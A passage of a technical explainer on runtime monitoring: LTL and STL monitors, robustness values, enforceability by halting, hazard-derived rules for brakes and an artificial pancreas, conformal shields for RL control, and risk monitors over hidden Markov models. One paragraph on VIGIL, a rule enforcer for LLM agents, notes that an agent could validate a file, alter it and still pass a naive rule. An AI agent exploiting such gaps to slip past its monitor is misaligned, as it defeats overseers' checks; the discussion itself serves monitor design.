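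Their example comes from C++ programs, where a thread may start before the program has initialised the objects that the thread needs. The rule ¬spawn U init forbids starting a thread before initialisation is complete. The verdict is inconclusive until one of these events happens. It becomes true if *init* comes first, at which point monitoring can stop, and false if *spawn* comes first. Bauer and colleagues object to using only two verdicts because the monitor would have to classify an unfinished run as a success or a failure.

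Their construction begins with two automata, one for the rule and one for its negation. These are Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept a trace if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The program discards every state from which the automaton cannot accept any continuation. If the observed trace leads to none of the remaining states in the rule's automaton, no continuation satisfies the rule and the verdict is false. If it leads to none of the remaining states in the negation's automaton, the verdict is true. The program then makes both automata deterministic, pairs them and minimises the result. For the thread rule, minimisation reduces the paired automaton from four states to three.

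The result is the smallest deterministic monitor for the rule, and it gives each verdict as soon as the trace determines whether the rule holds. The free software *LTL3 Tools* implements this construction. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) applies the same approach to a temporal logic for concurrent systems.

The construction finds the earliest verdict without considering the environment. It treats every sequence of label sets as a possible continuation, including sequences that are impossible in the building. The verdict on a dirty robot therefore stays inconclusive even when the laboratory is the only place the robot can go.

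### Rules that no finite run can break

No finite trace can violate or guarantee the rule that every request is eventually answered, G(request → F answer), because a pending request may still be answered and a later one may not be. A monitor for this rule therefore always gives an inconclusive verdict, and minimising it leaves a single state.

Adding a deadline of k steps makes this rule a safety property too, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as an answer is overdue. The engineer has to choose k, and a poor choice causes false or late alarms.

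LTLf also gives an answer for an episode that ends, but only at the end. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces rules on LLM agents, takes this approach. It can block a tool call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step, but it checks obligations that depend on a later step only when the run is over, which is too late to prevent the harm.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation can produce a verdict of true or false, and they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other rules, such as the washing rule with U in place of W. That rule is monitorable because a dirty robot could still enter the laboratory after any trace, and a monitor would detect this. But the monitor can't detect a violation by a robot that parks in the corridor and never washes. Some violations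 of a monitorable rule can therefore go undetected, so an engineer who wants to catch every violation needs a safety property.

Rules that can't be monitored are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues tested their construction on 97 usable LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications from real projects. For 43 of them (44 according to a later passage in the article), the monitor had a single state and could only output "inconclusive". Engineers had written these formulas for design specifications, where a proof about infinite runs makes sense. The result suggests that copying such specifications into a monitor is risky, because a monitor that can never raise an alarm gives the same output as one that has detected no violation.

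### The cost of the translation

In the worst case, the size of the monitor is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a function that exceeds 4 billion at n = 5. Translating the formula into Büchi automata can cause one exponential increase, and making them deterministic can cause another. Bauer and colleagues cite a matching lower bound, so for some rules no construction of a deterministic monitor can avoid this growth.

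In Bauer and colleagues' test, the monitors for the 54 formulas that could be monitored were far below this limit. Each monitor had about as many states as the length of its formula, and every monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata it came from. They acknowledge that this reflects the particular formulas in the collection, though these come from real applications.

When the deterministic automaton would be too large, the monitor can skip building it and track the set of possible states as it runs, as in the power-set table for the washing rule. It then computes only the sets that occur, but does more work per step.

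Less exact verdicts can be computed faster. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing the exact three-valued verdict for a trace is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the worst-case time grows exponentially. The paper describes an alternative that takes polynomial time but cannot recognise when part of a formula is impossible to satisfy. Bauer and colleagues give the example G(p ∨ F false), which means the same as Gp because "false" never becomes true. A monitor that evaluates the formula piece by piece would treat "F false" as still possible after p had failed, so it would never report the violation.

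### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider proved that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before the next one, every rule it can enforce is a safety property.

Such a monitor observes only the run in progress, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. This excludes some rules about information flow, such as a rule that a secret number must not affect a program's output, because checking it requires comparing runs with different secrets. The monitor must also stop the program if the steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it reaches them. Finally, the monitor must stop any unacceptable run after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these conditions is one for which every violation has a bad prefix.

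Schneider's monitors are security automata, which read each step a program is about to take. If the automaton has a move for that step, it makes the move and lets the program continue. Otherwise, it stops the program. For the washing robot, the automaton has no move from "contaminated" on {lab}. It doesn't need a "violated" state because it stops the robot before the rule is broken.

Halting cannot enforce every safety property, so the converse of Schneider's result is false. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program does not stop the clock, so the wait continues and the rule is broken. Halting does work if the limit is a number of execution steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Enforcing such a limit may achieve little, though. If the underwater vehicle has a deadline of 3 of its own steps, a monitor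 can enforce it by switching the vehicle off after the second step, which satisfies the rule but leaves the diver under water.

Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's setting by separating the events that a monitor can prevent, such as opening a door, from those that it can only observe, such as the passing of a second. Whether a rule is enforceable depends on this distinction. A monitor that can insert or replace actions can do more than one that only halts. For example, it could send the vehicle to the surface while there was still time.

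Schneider also points out two practical conditions. The program must not be able to overwrite the automaton's memory, or it could mark itself as clean. Each label must also cover every way of performing the action it names. A rule against sending messages after reading a file can fail if the program can send messages in a way the label *send* does not cover.

### Rules about the past

The washing rule as written looks ahead from the visit to the waste bay. One can also state it by looking back from the laboratory: whenever the robot is in the laboratory, it must not have visited the waste bay without washing since. Past-time LTL has operators for this. The formula φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true now if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after that one. The rule becomes

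G(lab → ¬(¬wash S waste))

The advantage is that a monitor can update "since" from its previous value. Let m(t) be the value of ¬wash S waste at step t. Then

m(t) = waste(t) ∨ (¬wash(t) ∧ m(t−1))

with m false before the run begins. The monitor raises an alarm when lab(t) and m(t) are both true. This is the robot's one bit again, and here it comes directly from the formula, with no guessing automaton, power-set construction or minimisation.

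*Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) presents an algorithm that turns any past-time formula into a program of this kind. The program's running time is proportional to the length of the trace, and its memory use depends only on the size of the formula. A formula with ten "since" operators needs about ten bits. Those bits can take 1,024 combinations of values, but the program never has to list them, so it avoids the exponential work of building an automaton.

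Restricting monitors to the past loses little. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the safety properties are exactly the rules of the form "at every step, the trace so far has property P". However, P can be any property of finite traces, and past-time LTL cannot express all of them. It can express the divers' deadline, which is broken at step t if *pickup* was true at step t − 3 and *surface* has been false at all three steps since. A long deadline makes the formula long, so a counter is simpler.

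Past-time rules suit permissions, where an action is allowed only if something else has already happened. Several of Li and colleagues' example rules for VIGIL have this form. One says that an LLM agent may hand over an output file only if the file has passed validation at some earlier point. Once the file passes, this condition stays true for the rest of the run, so an agent that validated a file, changed it and then handed it over would satisfy the formula. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that the agent has not changed the file since it last passed validation. A rule that also tracks which file the agent validated needs variables for data, which plain LTL does not have.

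## Rules about duration, size and accumulated amount

Labels in LTL are true or false, so a label such as "the motor is above 80 degrees" is true at both 81 degrees and 200 degrees, with no distinction between them. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes signals, which are quantities such as temperature or speed that change over time. It uses their numerical values to measure by how much a run satisfies or breaks a rule.

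### Robustness values

STL uses inequalities, called predicates, instead of labels. For example, "the temperature x is above 80" becomes x − 80 > 0. STL also adds a time interval to the temporal operators of LTL. G[a,b] φ means that φ is true at every moment from a to b time units from now, and F[a,b] φ means that φ is true at some moment in that interval.

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) recursively defines a formula's robustness value, ρ. The paper counts a run as satisfying the formula if ρ is positive or zero, and as breaking it if ρ is negative.

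| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t until t′ |

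Suppose that the washing robot's motor can run hot for a short time, and a rule forbids five consecutive readings above 80 degrees. In other words, every window of five readings must contain at least one reading of 80 or less. Seven readings contain three such windows, so the formula is

G[0,2] F[0,4] (80 − x ≥ 0)

The readings are 78, 81, 82, 83, 82, 81, 79. Subtracting each from 80 gives its margin, and F takes the largest margin in each window:

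| Window | Margins | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Readings 1 to 5 | 2, −1, −2, −3, −2 | 2 |
| Readings 2 to 6 | −1, −2, −3, −2, −1 | −1 |
| Readings 3 to 7 | −2, −3, −2, −1, 1 | 1 |

G takes the smallest of these three values, so the robustness is −1. Readings 2 to 6 break the rule, although each is acceptable alone.

The robustness value of −1 means that the run would have satisfied the rule if either of the 81-degree readings had been one degree lower. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, the verdict stays the same as long as every margin changes by less than the size of the robustness value. A thermometer accurate to half a degree therefore could not have produced this violation by mistake.

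A robustness value measures the size of a violation but not its duration. With a limit of 80 degrees, sixty consecutive readings of 81 give −1, the same value as a single reading of 81. The value can also mislead when a rule combines several quantities, because the minimum then compares values in different units, such as degrees and metres per second. Engineers have to put the quantities on a common scale first, and the choice of scale affects which quantity determines the result.

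Researchers also use robustness values to train policies. But *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) both point out that dependence on earlier states makes this difficult.

### Verdicts before the window closes

For an unfinished run, Deshmukh and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the final robustness value across all possible continuations. The verdict is false if the upper bound is negative and true if the lower bound is positive. If the bounds have opposite signs, the verdict is inconclusive, which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls "unknown".

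For the motor, suppose that the thermometer can show anything from 0 to 150 degrees. A future margin then lies between −70 and 80.

| Readings so far | Latest temperature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | −70 | 80 |
| 2 | 81 | −70 | 80 |
| 3 | 82 | −2 | 80 |
| 4 | 83 | −2 | 80 |
| 5 | 82 | −2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 79 | −1 | −1 |

After the third reading, the final value can't be worse than −2, because every window now contains a reading of 82 or less. After the fifth, four consecutive readings have been too hot, but the upper bound is still positive because a cool sixth reading would prevent a violation. The sixth reading makes both bounds −1, so the verdict is final even though the last window has not closed.

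A counter of consecutive hot readings would detect the violation at the same step and use less memory. The bounds also give information about the size of the violation.

Like the verdicts of an LTL monitor, the bounds do not account for how the environment behaves. If the fifth reading had been 90 and the motor could cool by at most 3 degrees between readings, the sixth reading would have to be at least 87. The violation would already be certain at the fifth reading, but the upper bound would still be 2.

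The method stores few values. When it looks for the largest margin in a moving window, it can discard an earlier margin as soon as a later one is at least as large, because the later one will stay in the window longer. For a rule such as "the temperature never exceeds 80", it needs to store only the smallest margin so far. For several common forms of rules with windows, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that memory grows with the number of readings in the longest window, even if the run has no time limit.

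They tested the method on simulations of car systems and on an automatic grader for an online course. Stopping a simulation once the verdict was certain saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time in most experiments, while the monitoring added less than 1 per cent.

### Adding up separate periods

The motor rule limits the length of one continuous hot period, whereas some rules limit the total length of several periods. Chen and colleagues give an example from IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for solar panels and other small power sources that connect to the grid. Such a source may push the voltage above 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any one-minute window, whether in one spike or many.

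They express such rules by adding an operator to STL that requires φ to be true for at least a given total time within an interval. An upper limit on bad time is then written as a lower limit on good time. For example, the voltage must be below the threshold for a total of at least 59,998.4 of every 60,000 milliseconds.

The robustness value follows the same logic. Suppose that at most two of the motor's seven readings may exceed 80, so at least five must be 80 or less. Sorted from largest to smallest, the margins are 2, 1, −1, −1, −2, −2, −3. The robustness value is the fifth largest, −2. To satisfy the rule, three more readings would have to drop to 80. The smallest corrections that achieve this are to both 81s and one of the 82s, and the largest of them is 2 degrees.

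Chen and colleagues claim that ordinary STL cannot express such totals at all. This seems too strong for the signals they consider, which a sensor samples at fixed steps. An ordinary formula can list all 21 combinations of five readings out of seven and require all five readings in at least one combination to be cool. But listing combinations is impractical for the voltage rule, where a window sampled every 0.1 milliseconds has 600,000 readings, so in practice the new operator is needed.

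A monitor that gives only a true-or-false verdict can store the times of the last 16 high readings instead of all 600,000 readings, because the rule allows 16 high readings per window. When another high reading arrives, the rule is broken if the oldest of those 16 is still inside the window.

### Doses and wear

Suppose that each trip to the waste bay now exposes the washing robot to 3 units of radiation, and that its limit is 10 units per episode.

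| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dose | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Limit minus total | 7 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

A blocking monitor would have to refuse the fourth trip, which would use 3 units of the budget when only 1 remains.

A finite automaton can still check this rule with five memory states: 0, 3, 6, 9 and "violated". If a trip could add any whole number of units, the automaton would need 12 states, one for each total from 0 to 10 and one for the violation.

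A monitor with a finite number of memory states cannot track totals with no upper limit or doses that can be any real number. Suppose one robot has absorbed 9.2 units and another 9.3. A further dose of 0.75 breaks the rule for the second robot but not for the first, so the monitor needs a different memory state for each. For any two different totals below the limit, some further dose breaks the rule for one but not the other. There are infinitely many such totals, so the monitor would need infinitely many states.

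The monitor then needs a register, a variable that holds a number. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) defines a register machine as an automaton whose transitions can also test and update a fixed set of whole-number registers. In the simplest version, the counter machine, transitions can only reset a register, add one to it or compare it with another. This is enough for the drinks machine in the earlier example, with one register for coins and another for drinks. Totalling doses of different sizes also requires adding one number to another. The register monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) can do this, and can also subtract, multiply and divide.

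Computers store many fractions only approximately, and the errors can change a monitor's verdict. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding a dose of 0.1 a hundred times gives slightly less than 10. If the rule requires the total to stay below 10, the monitor would miss the violation at the hundredth dose. Recording each dose as a whole number of tenths avoids the problem.

Some amounts fade over time. If a patient's body eliminates half of a drug between doses, repeated doses of 3 units leave totals of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625 units. The total approaches 6, whereas a simple sum would pass 10 at the fourth dose. Wear can depend on both size and duration. If heat damages the motor in proportion to the number of degrees above 80, the seven readings contribute 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 units of damage.

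The monitor can add such a total to the state as another signal. The dose rule then becomes G(10 − total ≥ 0), an invariant on the enlarged state, and its robustness value is the smallest dose allowance remaining at any point in the run.

### Where the rules come from

Engineers can write rules in temporal logic, but they still have to decide which rules they need. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) observe that most monitoring frameworks focus on how to monitor and take the rules as given. They derive rules using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the way a system's parts interact.

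The analysis starts with the losses that must not occur, such as an injury in a collision, and then lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as driving too close to the car in front. The analysts next draw a diagram of which component controls which, and ask how each control action could cause a hazard. STPA gives them four headings. Here they are for an automatic emergency brake:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
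|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not brake when a collision is imminent |
| Given when it should not be | The controller brakes with no obstacle nearby |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller brakes after the car has already come too close |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller brakes, but not for long enough |

The last two headings prompt analysts to look for hazards of order and duration, which a list of dangerous states could easily leave out.

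Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe action and write monitor rules to detect those causes. In one scenario, the brake controller starts braking but fails to report this to the speed controller, which keeps accelerating. A suitable rule requires the reported braking status to be nonzero whenever the car slows faster than a set rate. Gautham and colleagues injected this fault into a simulation. The gap to the obstacle shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4, and a monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before that. Monitors at the speed controller and on the communication network did not detect it because those parts were working correctly.

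This was a demonstration on two scenarios, so it does not show how many hazards the analysis would miss. STPA also leaves numbers to be filled in, such as the rate of slowing in the rule above. These can come from physics, expert judgement or data.

### A monitor for an artificial pancreas

In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) took their rules from this kind of hazard analysis and their thresholds from data. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and sets the rate of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures and death, while too little can damage tissue.

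Their monitor reads the glucose level, the insulin on board (the insulin from earlier doses that is still active), and how fast each is changing. It has 12 rules. One of them is

G((glucose > target ∧ glucose rising ∧ insulin on board falling ∧ insulin on board < β₁) → ¬decrease insulin)

If glucose is high and rising, and the insulin on board is low and falling, the controller must not reduce the dose. The formula checks one moment at a time, but it takes earlier doses into account through the insulin on board, which is a fading total like the one in the drug example.

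The threshold β₁ differs between patients. To find each patient's threshold, Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the controller's software in simulation and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. An optimiser then placed the threshold as close to the hazardous data as possible while still covering all of it, because a looser threshold would cause more false alarms and a tighter one would miss hazards.

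They tested the monitor on 20 simulated patients with two controllers, each in its own simulator. Each controller ran in 8,820 simulations of about 12 hours, and more than a third of the simulations led to a hazard. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards the monitor detects.

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
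|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Model that predicts glucose | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Neural network with memory (LSTM) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| STL rules without fitted thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| STL rules with fitted thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |

These scores are for individual time steps, and an alarm counts as correct if a hazard follows within a set time. The fitted monitor did worse when scored by whole simulations, with F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.87 and false-positive rates of 12 and 10 per cent.

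The average lead time was about two hours, or 24 of the controller's five-minute steps. Zhou and colleagues then let the monitor override the pump, stopping insulin if it predicted too much insulin and giving the maximum dose if it predicted too little. This prevented 54 per cent of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree warned earlier, but with the same response it prevented only 40 per cent and caused 227 new hazards, because it raised so many false alarms. They attribute the remaining hazards partly to the equipment, because the only means of intervention is an insulin pump, which can withhold insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered.

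For the three patients whose results the article compares, the miss rate was at most 2 per cent with thresholds fitted to each patient, and between 21 and 28 per cent with thresholds from other patients.

The experiment was simulated, with no meals or exercise and with sensors that worked correctly. The training and test faults came from the same set of fault types, so an unfamiliar fault might be harder to detect. Neither controller used reinforcement learning. The monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers could attach it to a learned policy, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work there.

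### A calibrated margin for a learned policy

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, do test an STL rule on a learned policy. The policy sets the engine throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter jet to hold a target speed. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. The basic rule is that the speed must stay within 5 per cent of the target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run:

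G[50,60] (0.05 − |speed − target| / target ≥ 0)

A shield checks the policy's throttle commands against this rule. It predicts the next speed with a simple linear model, then adds a margin for error. The designer sets this margin using conformal prediction, by running the model on data it was not fitted to and sorting the errors by size. With 99 errors and a target of 70 per cent, the margin is the 70th smallest error. If new errors come from the same distribution as the old ones, the next error has at least a 70 per cent chance of falling within the margin.

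Beirami and Islam use this 70 per cent level. The shield repeats the prediction over six steps of 0.1 seconds and calculates the worst robustness value within the margins. It looks for a throttle setting that keeps this value positive. If there is none, it picks the one that makes the value highest.

The experiment compared the policy alone, the policy with a simple limit on how fast the throttle can change, and the policy with the conformal shield. Each ran 20 times at each of four difficulty levels. All three always satisfied the rule at the two easiest levels. The hardest level tightened the rule to 2 per cent over the last 5 seconds and added different aerodynamics, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target. At that level, the policy alone satisfied the rule in 60 per cent of runs, the policy with the throttle limit in 75 per cent, and the policy with the conformal shield in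 95 per cent.

That is 12, 15 and 19 runs out of 20. The gap between 12 and 19 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02 on Fisher's exact test), but the gap between 15 and 19 could well be (p ≈ 0.18). So it is unclear how much the conformal margin adds beyond smoothing the throttle. The shield also made the aircraft slower to respond. After a change of target in normal conditions, its speed took 6.3 seconds to settle, compared with 2.3 seconds under the policy alone.

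The 95 per cent is an observed result, and the formal guarantee is much weaker. It is that the error of a single prediction will fall within its margin 70 per cent of the time. If the errors at six steps were independent, all six would fall within their margins only about 12 per cent of the time. An error outside its margin does not always break the rule, which helps to explain why the shield did better in practice.

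The guarantee also assumes that errors during use resemble those in the calibration data, which came from the unshielded policy in normal conditions. If conditions change, a larger margin can preserve the guarantee, but only if the new distribution stays within a chosen distance of the old one, as measured by an f-divergence. Beirami and Islam make the larger margin optional and do not show that the distribution in their hardest test stays within any such distance.

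Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, address a similar problem for STL rules learned from data. They refine the learned rule on a small set of runs from deployment, then estimate how much more or less likely each kind of run is in deployment than in training, and weight the calibration errors accordingly. They estimate the change between training and deployment instead of assuming a limit on it, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

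## Estimating risk before a rule is broken

An automaton reports a violation as soon as the labels make it certain. For the washing rule, the unwashed robot is by then in the laboratory, although the violation may have been likely for some time. Suppose that a dirty robot is in the corridor, and that its policy chooses the sink with probability 0.5, the laboratory with probability 0.3 and the waste bay with probability 0.2. The laboratory door still sticks one time in ten. Let p be the probability that the robot enters the laboratory before it washes. It enters at the next step with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the door sticks (0.03) or the robot goes to the waste bay (0.2), it will be dirty in the corridor again, so

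p = 0.27 + 0.23p

which gives p ≈ 0.35. The automaton's verdict on this robot is "inconclusive". The verdict on a clean robot is also "inconclusive", even though a clean robot in the corridor cannot break the rule within the next two steps.

An automaton also treats every label as correct. Suppose the sensor at the sink wrongly reports a wash at 1 per cent of steps. One such report switches the memory from "contaminated" to "clean", and only another visit to the waste bay switches it back. If a dirty robot waits in the corridor for 70 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 per cent.

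*Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Torfah, 2025) gives an example that involves both problems. An aircraft is coming in to land while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor gets the vehicles' positions only from an imperfect perception system and has to warn the aircraft before a collision, so it needs to estimate the probability of a collision.

### The risk of a trace

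The risk of a trace is the probability, given the observations so far, that the system has broken the rule or will break it. A formal definition comes from van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*. Let τ be the observed trace and π a path, meaning a sequence of true states that could have produced it. Then

R(τ) = Σ P(π | τ) · r(last state of π)

where the sum runs over all such paths. The function r says how dangerous a state is. It can be 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest, or it can be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps.

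For example, suppose that one robot in ten is contaminated when its run begins, and that its condition stays the same throughout the run. A sensor reads positive with probability 0.8 if the robot is contaminated and 0.1 if it is not. To find the risk, the monitor multiplies the probabilities for each case and divides the "contaminated" result by the total:

| Readings | Contaminated | Not contaminated | Risk |
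|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Positive | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Positive, positive | 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.88 |
| Positive, negative | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.16 |

If the alarm threshold is 0.5, it takes two positive readings to raise an alarm. A monitor that ignored earlier readings would compute 0.47 each time and never raise one. Unlike with the washing rule, the monitor needs memory here only because each reading is unreliable.

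The calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent once the robot's condition is fixed. But if a speck of dirt on the sensor caused the first false positive, it will probably cause the next one too. If the second reading always repeats the first, it adds no information and the risk stays at 0.47. A monitor that assumed independence would report 0.88 after the second positive reading and 0.98 after the third.

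### Monitors for hidden Markov models

The robot's condition was fixed in that example, but hidden states usually change during a run. A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes such a system with a set of states that the monitor cannot see, the probability P(s′ | s) of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability O(z | s) of each observation z in each state. An HMM has no actions, so if an agent controls the system, the transition probabilities already include the agent's choices.

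The monitor keeps a belief b, which gives the probability that the system is now in each state. When a new observation z arrives, it does four things:

1. It predicts the next state from the old belief: b̄(s′) = Σ b(s) P(s′ | s), summed over all states s.
2. It multiplies each b̄(s′) by O(z | s′) and divides the results by their total, so that they add up to 1. This is the new belief.
3. It computes the risk, Σ b(s) r(s), where r(s) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within a horizon of h steps.
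4. It raises an alarm if the risk is above a threshold λ.

Van der Maas and Junges illustrate this with a simplified car that can be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. From a dry road, it moves to ice with probability 0.9 and leaves the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it moves to a dry road with probability 0.5, and stays on ice or leaves the road with probability 0.25 each. Once off the road, it stays off. The sensor detects a dry road correctly but reads "icy" both on ice and off the road.

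| Step | Reading | Belief: dry | Belief: ice | Belief: off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | icy | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | icy | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Before the third reading arrives, the monitor predicts that the car will be on a dry road with probability 0.45, on ice with probability 0.225 and off the road with probability 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.325. The reading "icy" rules out the dry road. The other two probabilities add up to 0.55, so the car is off the road with probability 0.325 / 0.55 = 13/22, or about 0.59.

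The last column gives the risk with a horizon of zero, since it concerns only where the car is now. With a horizon of one step, r is 0.1 on a dry road, 0.25 on ice and 1 off the road. The risk after the first icy reading is then 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325. At a threshold of 0.25, the monitor with a one-step horizon raises its alarm at step 2, and the one with a horizon of zero raises it at step 3. The drawback of the earlier warning is that 67.5 per cent of cars that trigger it will still be on the road one step later.

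The threshold should depend on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm. If it is c times as bad, and an alarm always prevents the harm, then raising the alarm is the better choice when the risk is above 1/(1 + c). For c = 19, the threshold is 0.05.

### Automata with no missed and no false alarms

Updating a belief over thousands of states at every step can be too much for a small device, and a safety engineer may want to validate the monitor before deployment. Van der Maas and Junges therefore replace the calculation with an automaton that reads the observations. For the icy road, the automaton only needs to count icy readings since the last dry one. After a dry reading, the car is certain to be on the road. After one icy reading the risk is 0.1, and after two it is 0.59. With a threshold of 0.25 and no look-ahead, raising the alarm after two icy readings in a row gives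 the same verdicts as the full calculation.

In general, they use two thresholds. A trace is a missed alarm if its risk is above the upper threshold but the automaton raises no alarm, and a false alarm if its risk is below the lower threshold but the automaton raises one. Either verdict is acceptable for traces whose risk is in between. An automaton is correct if it has no missed or false alarms on any trace up to a maximum length, which they call the horizon. This horizon is different from the look-ahead horizon h above.

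"Correct" here means that the alarms match the risk, even if an accident doesn't follow every one. When the automaton raises an alarm after "dry, icy, icy", the car is still on the road in 9 cases out of 22.

L*, a standard algorithm for learning automata, is used to find a correct automaton through two kinds of query. The first checks whether a particular trace should raise an alarm, which the belief calculation can determine. Once L* has enough answers to propose an automaton, the second checks whether the proposal is correct. A verifier either confirms that it is or returns a trace that the automaton misclassifies, which L* uses to improve the automaton.

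Verification is hard because 32 possible observations at each step give about 10¹⁵ traces of ten steps. The verifier treats the search as a game in which a player chooses a trace in advance, one observation per step, without seeing the hidden state. The model then runs and restarts from the beginning whenever an observation differs from the chosen one. Only runs that match the whole trace reach the end, so the probability of ending in danger equals the risk of the trace. For "dry, icy, icy", each attempt matches the trace with probability 0.55 and both matches it and ends off the road with probability 0.325, so the risk is again 0.325/0.55 ≈ 0.59. The automaton can miss an alarm if the player can find a trace whose risk is above the threshold but that doesn't trigger the automaton.

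Software for this kind of game can search for such a trace without trying every trace. But van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether an automaton is correct is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The experiments covered six families of models, including aircraft landings and the game of snakes and ladders. They ran L* with the verifier and also with a simpler check, which samples up to 100,000 random traces and compares the automaton's verdicts with the true risk. Automata learned with the simpler check missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, although none raised false alarms. With the verifier, every automaton that L* finished learning was correct. Automata were two to five times smaller when there was a gap between the thresholds, because L* did not have to get the borderline traces right.

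The maximum trace length is a serious restriction. For an aircraft-landing model with 128 states, verifying a 394-state automaton on traces of up to 10 steps took about 21 minutes for missed alarms and 8 minutes for false alarms. For a three-state icy-road model, one check took less than a second at a maximum length of 10 and about 21 minutes at 25. A monitor for a robot that runs all day would have to handle traces far longer than those the verifier covers.

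### Cautious monitors

A verified automaton can be wrong if its HMM is wrong, and engineers rarely know the HMM's exact probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition and starting probability with an interval. The resulting interval HMM represents every HMM whose probabilities lie inside the intervals. The paper's monitor computes the highest risk that any of these HMMs assigns to the observed trace.

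In the contamination sensor example, suppose the engineer knows only that between 5 and 20 per cent of robots start out contaminated. After one positive reading, the risk is 0.30 at the lower end and 0.67 at the upper end, so the monitor reports 0.67. If the true figure is 10 per cent, the correct risk is 0.47, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The monitor's estimate exceeds the threshold after a single reading, so it raises more false alarms.

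Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never lower than the best possible estimate from the same observations. An interval monitor is cautious if the true HMM is among those that its interval HMM covers, because it reports the highest risk over all of them, which cannot be lower than the risk under the true one.

The method learns the intervals from recorded runs in which the true states are known. Every interval starts out wide, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and has a strength n, which says how many observations it counts for. If a state occurs N times in the new data and a particular transition follows k of those times, each end of the interval moves to

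(n × old value + k) / (n + N)

With n = 10, N = 100 and k = 25, the interval shrinks to between 0.23 and 0.32. If the new frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method can use a smaller n to give the new data more weight. It also looks for traces where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and collects more runs that pass through similar states.

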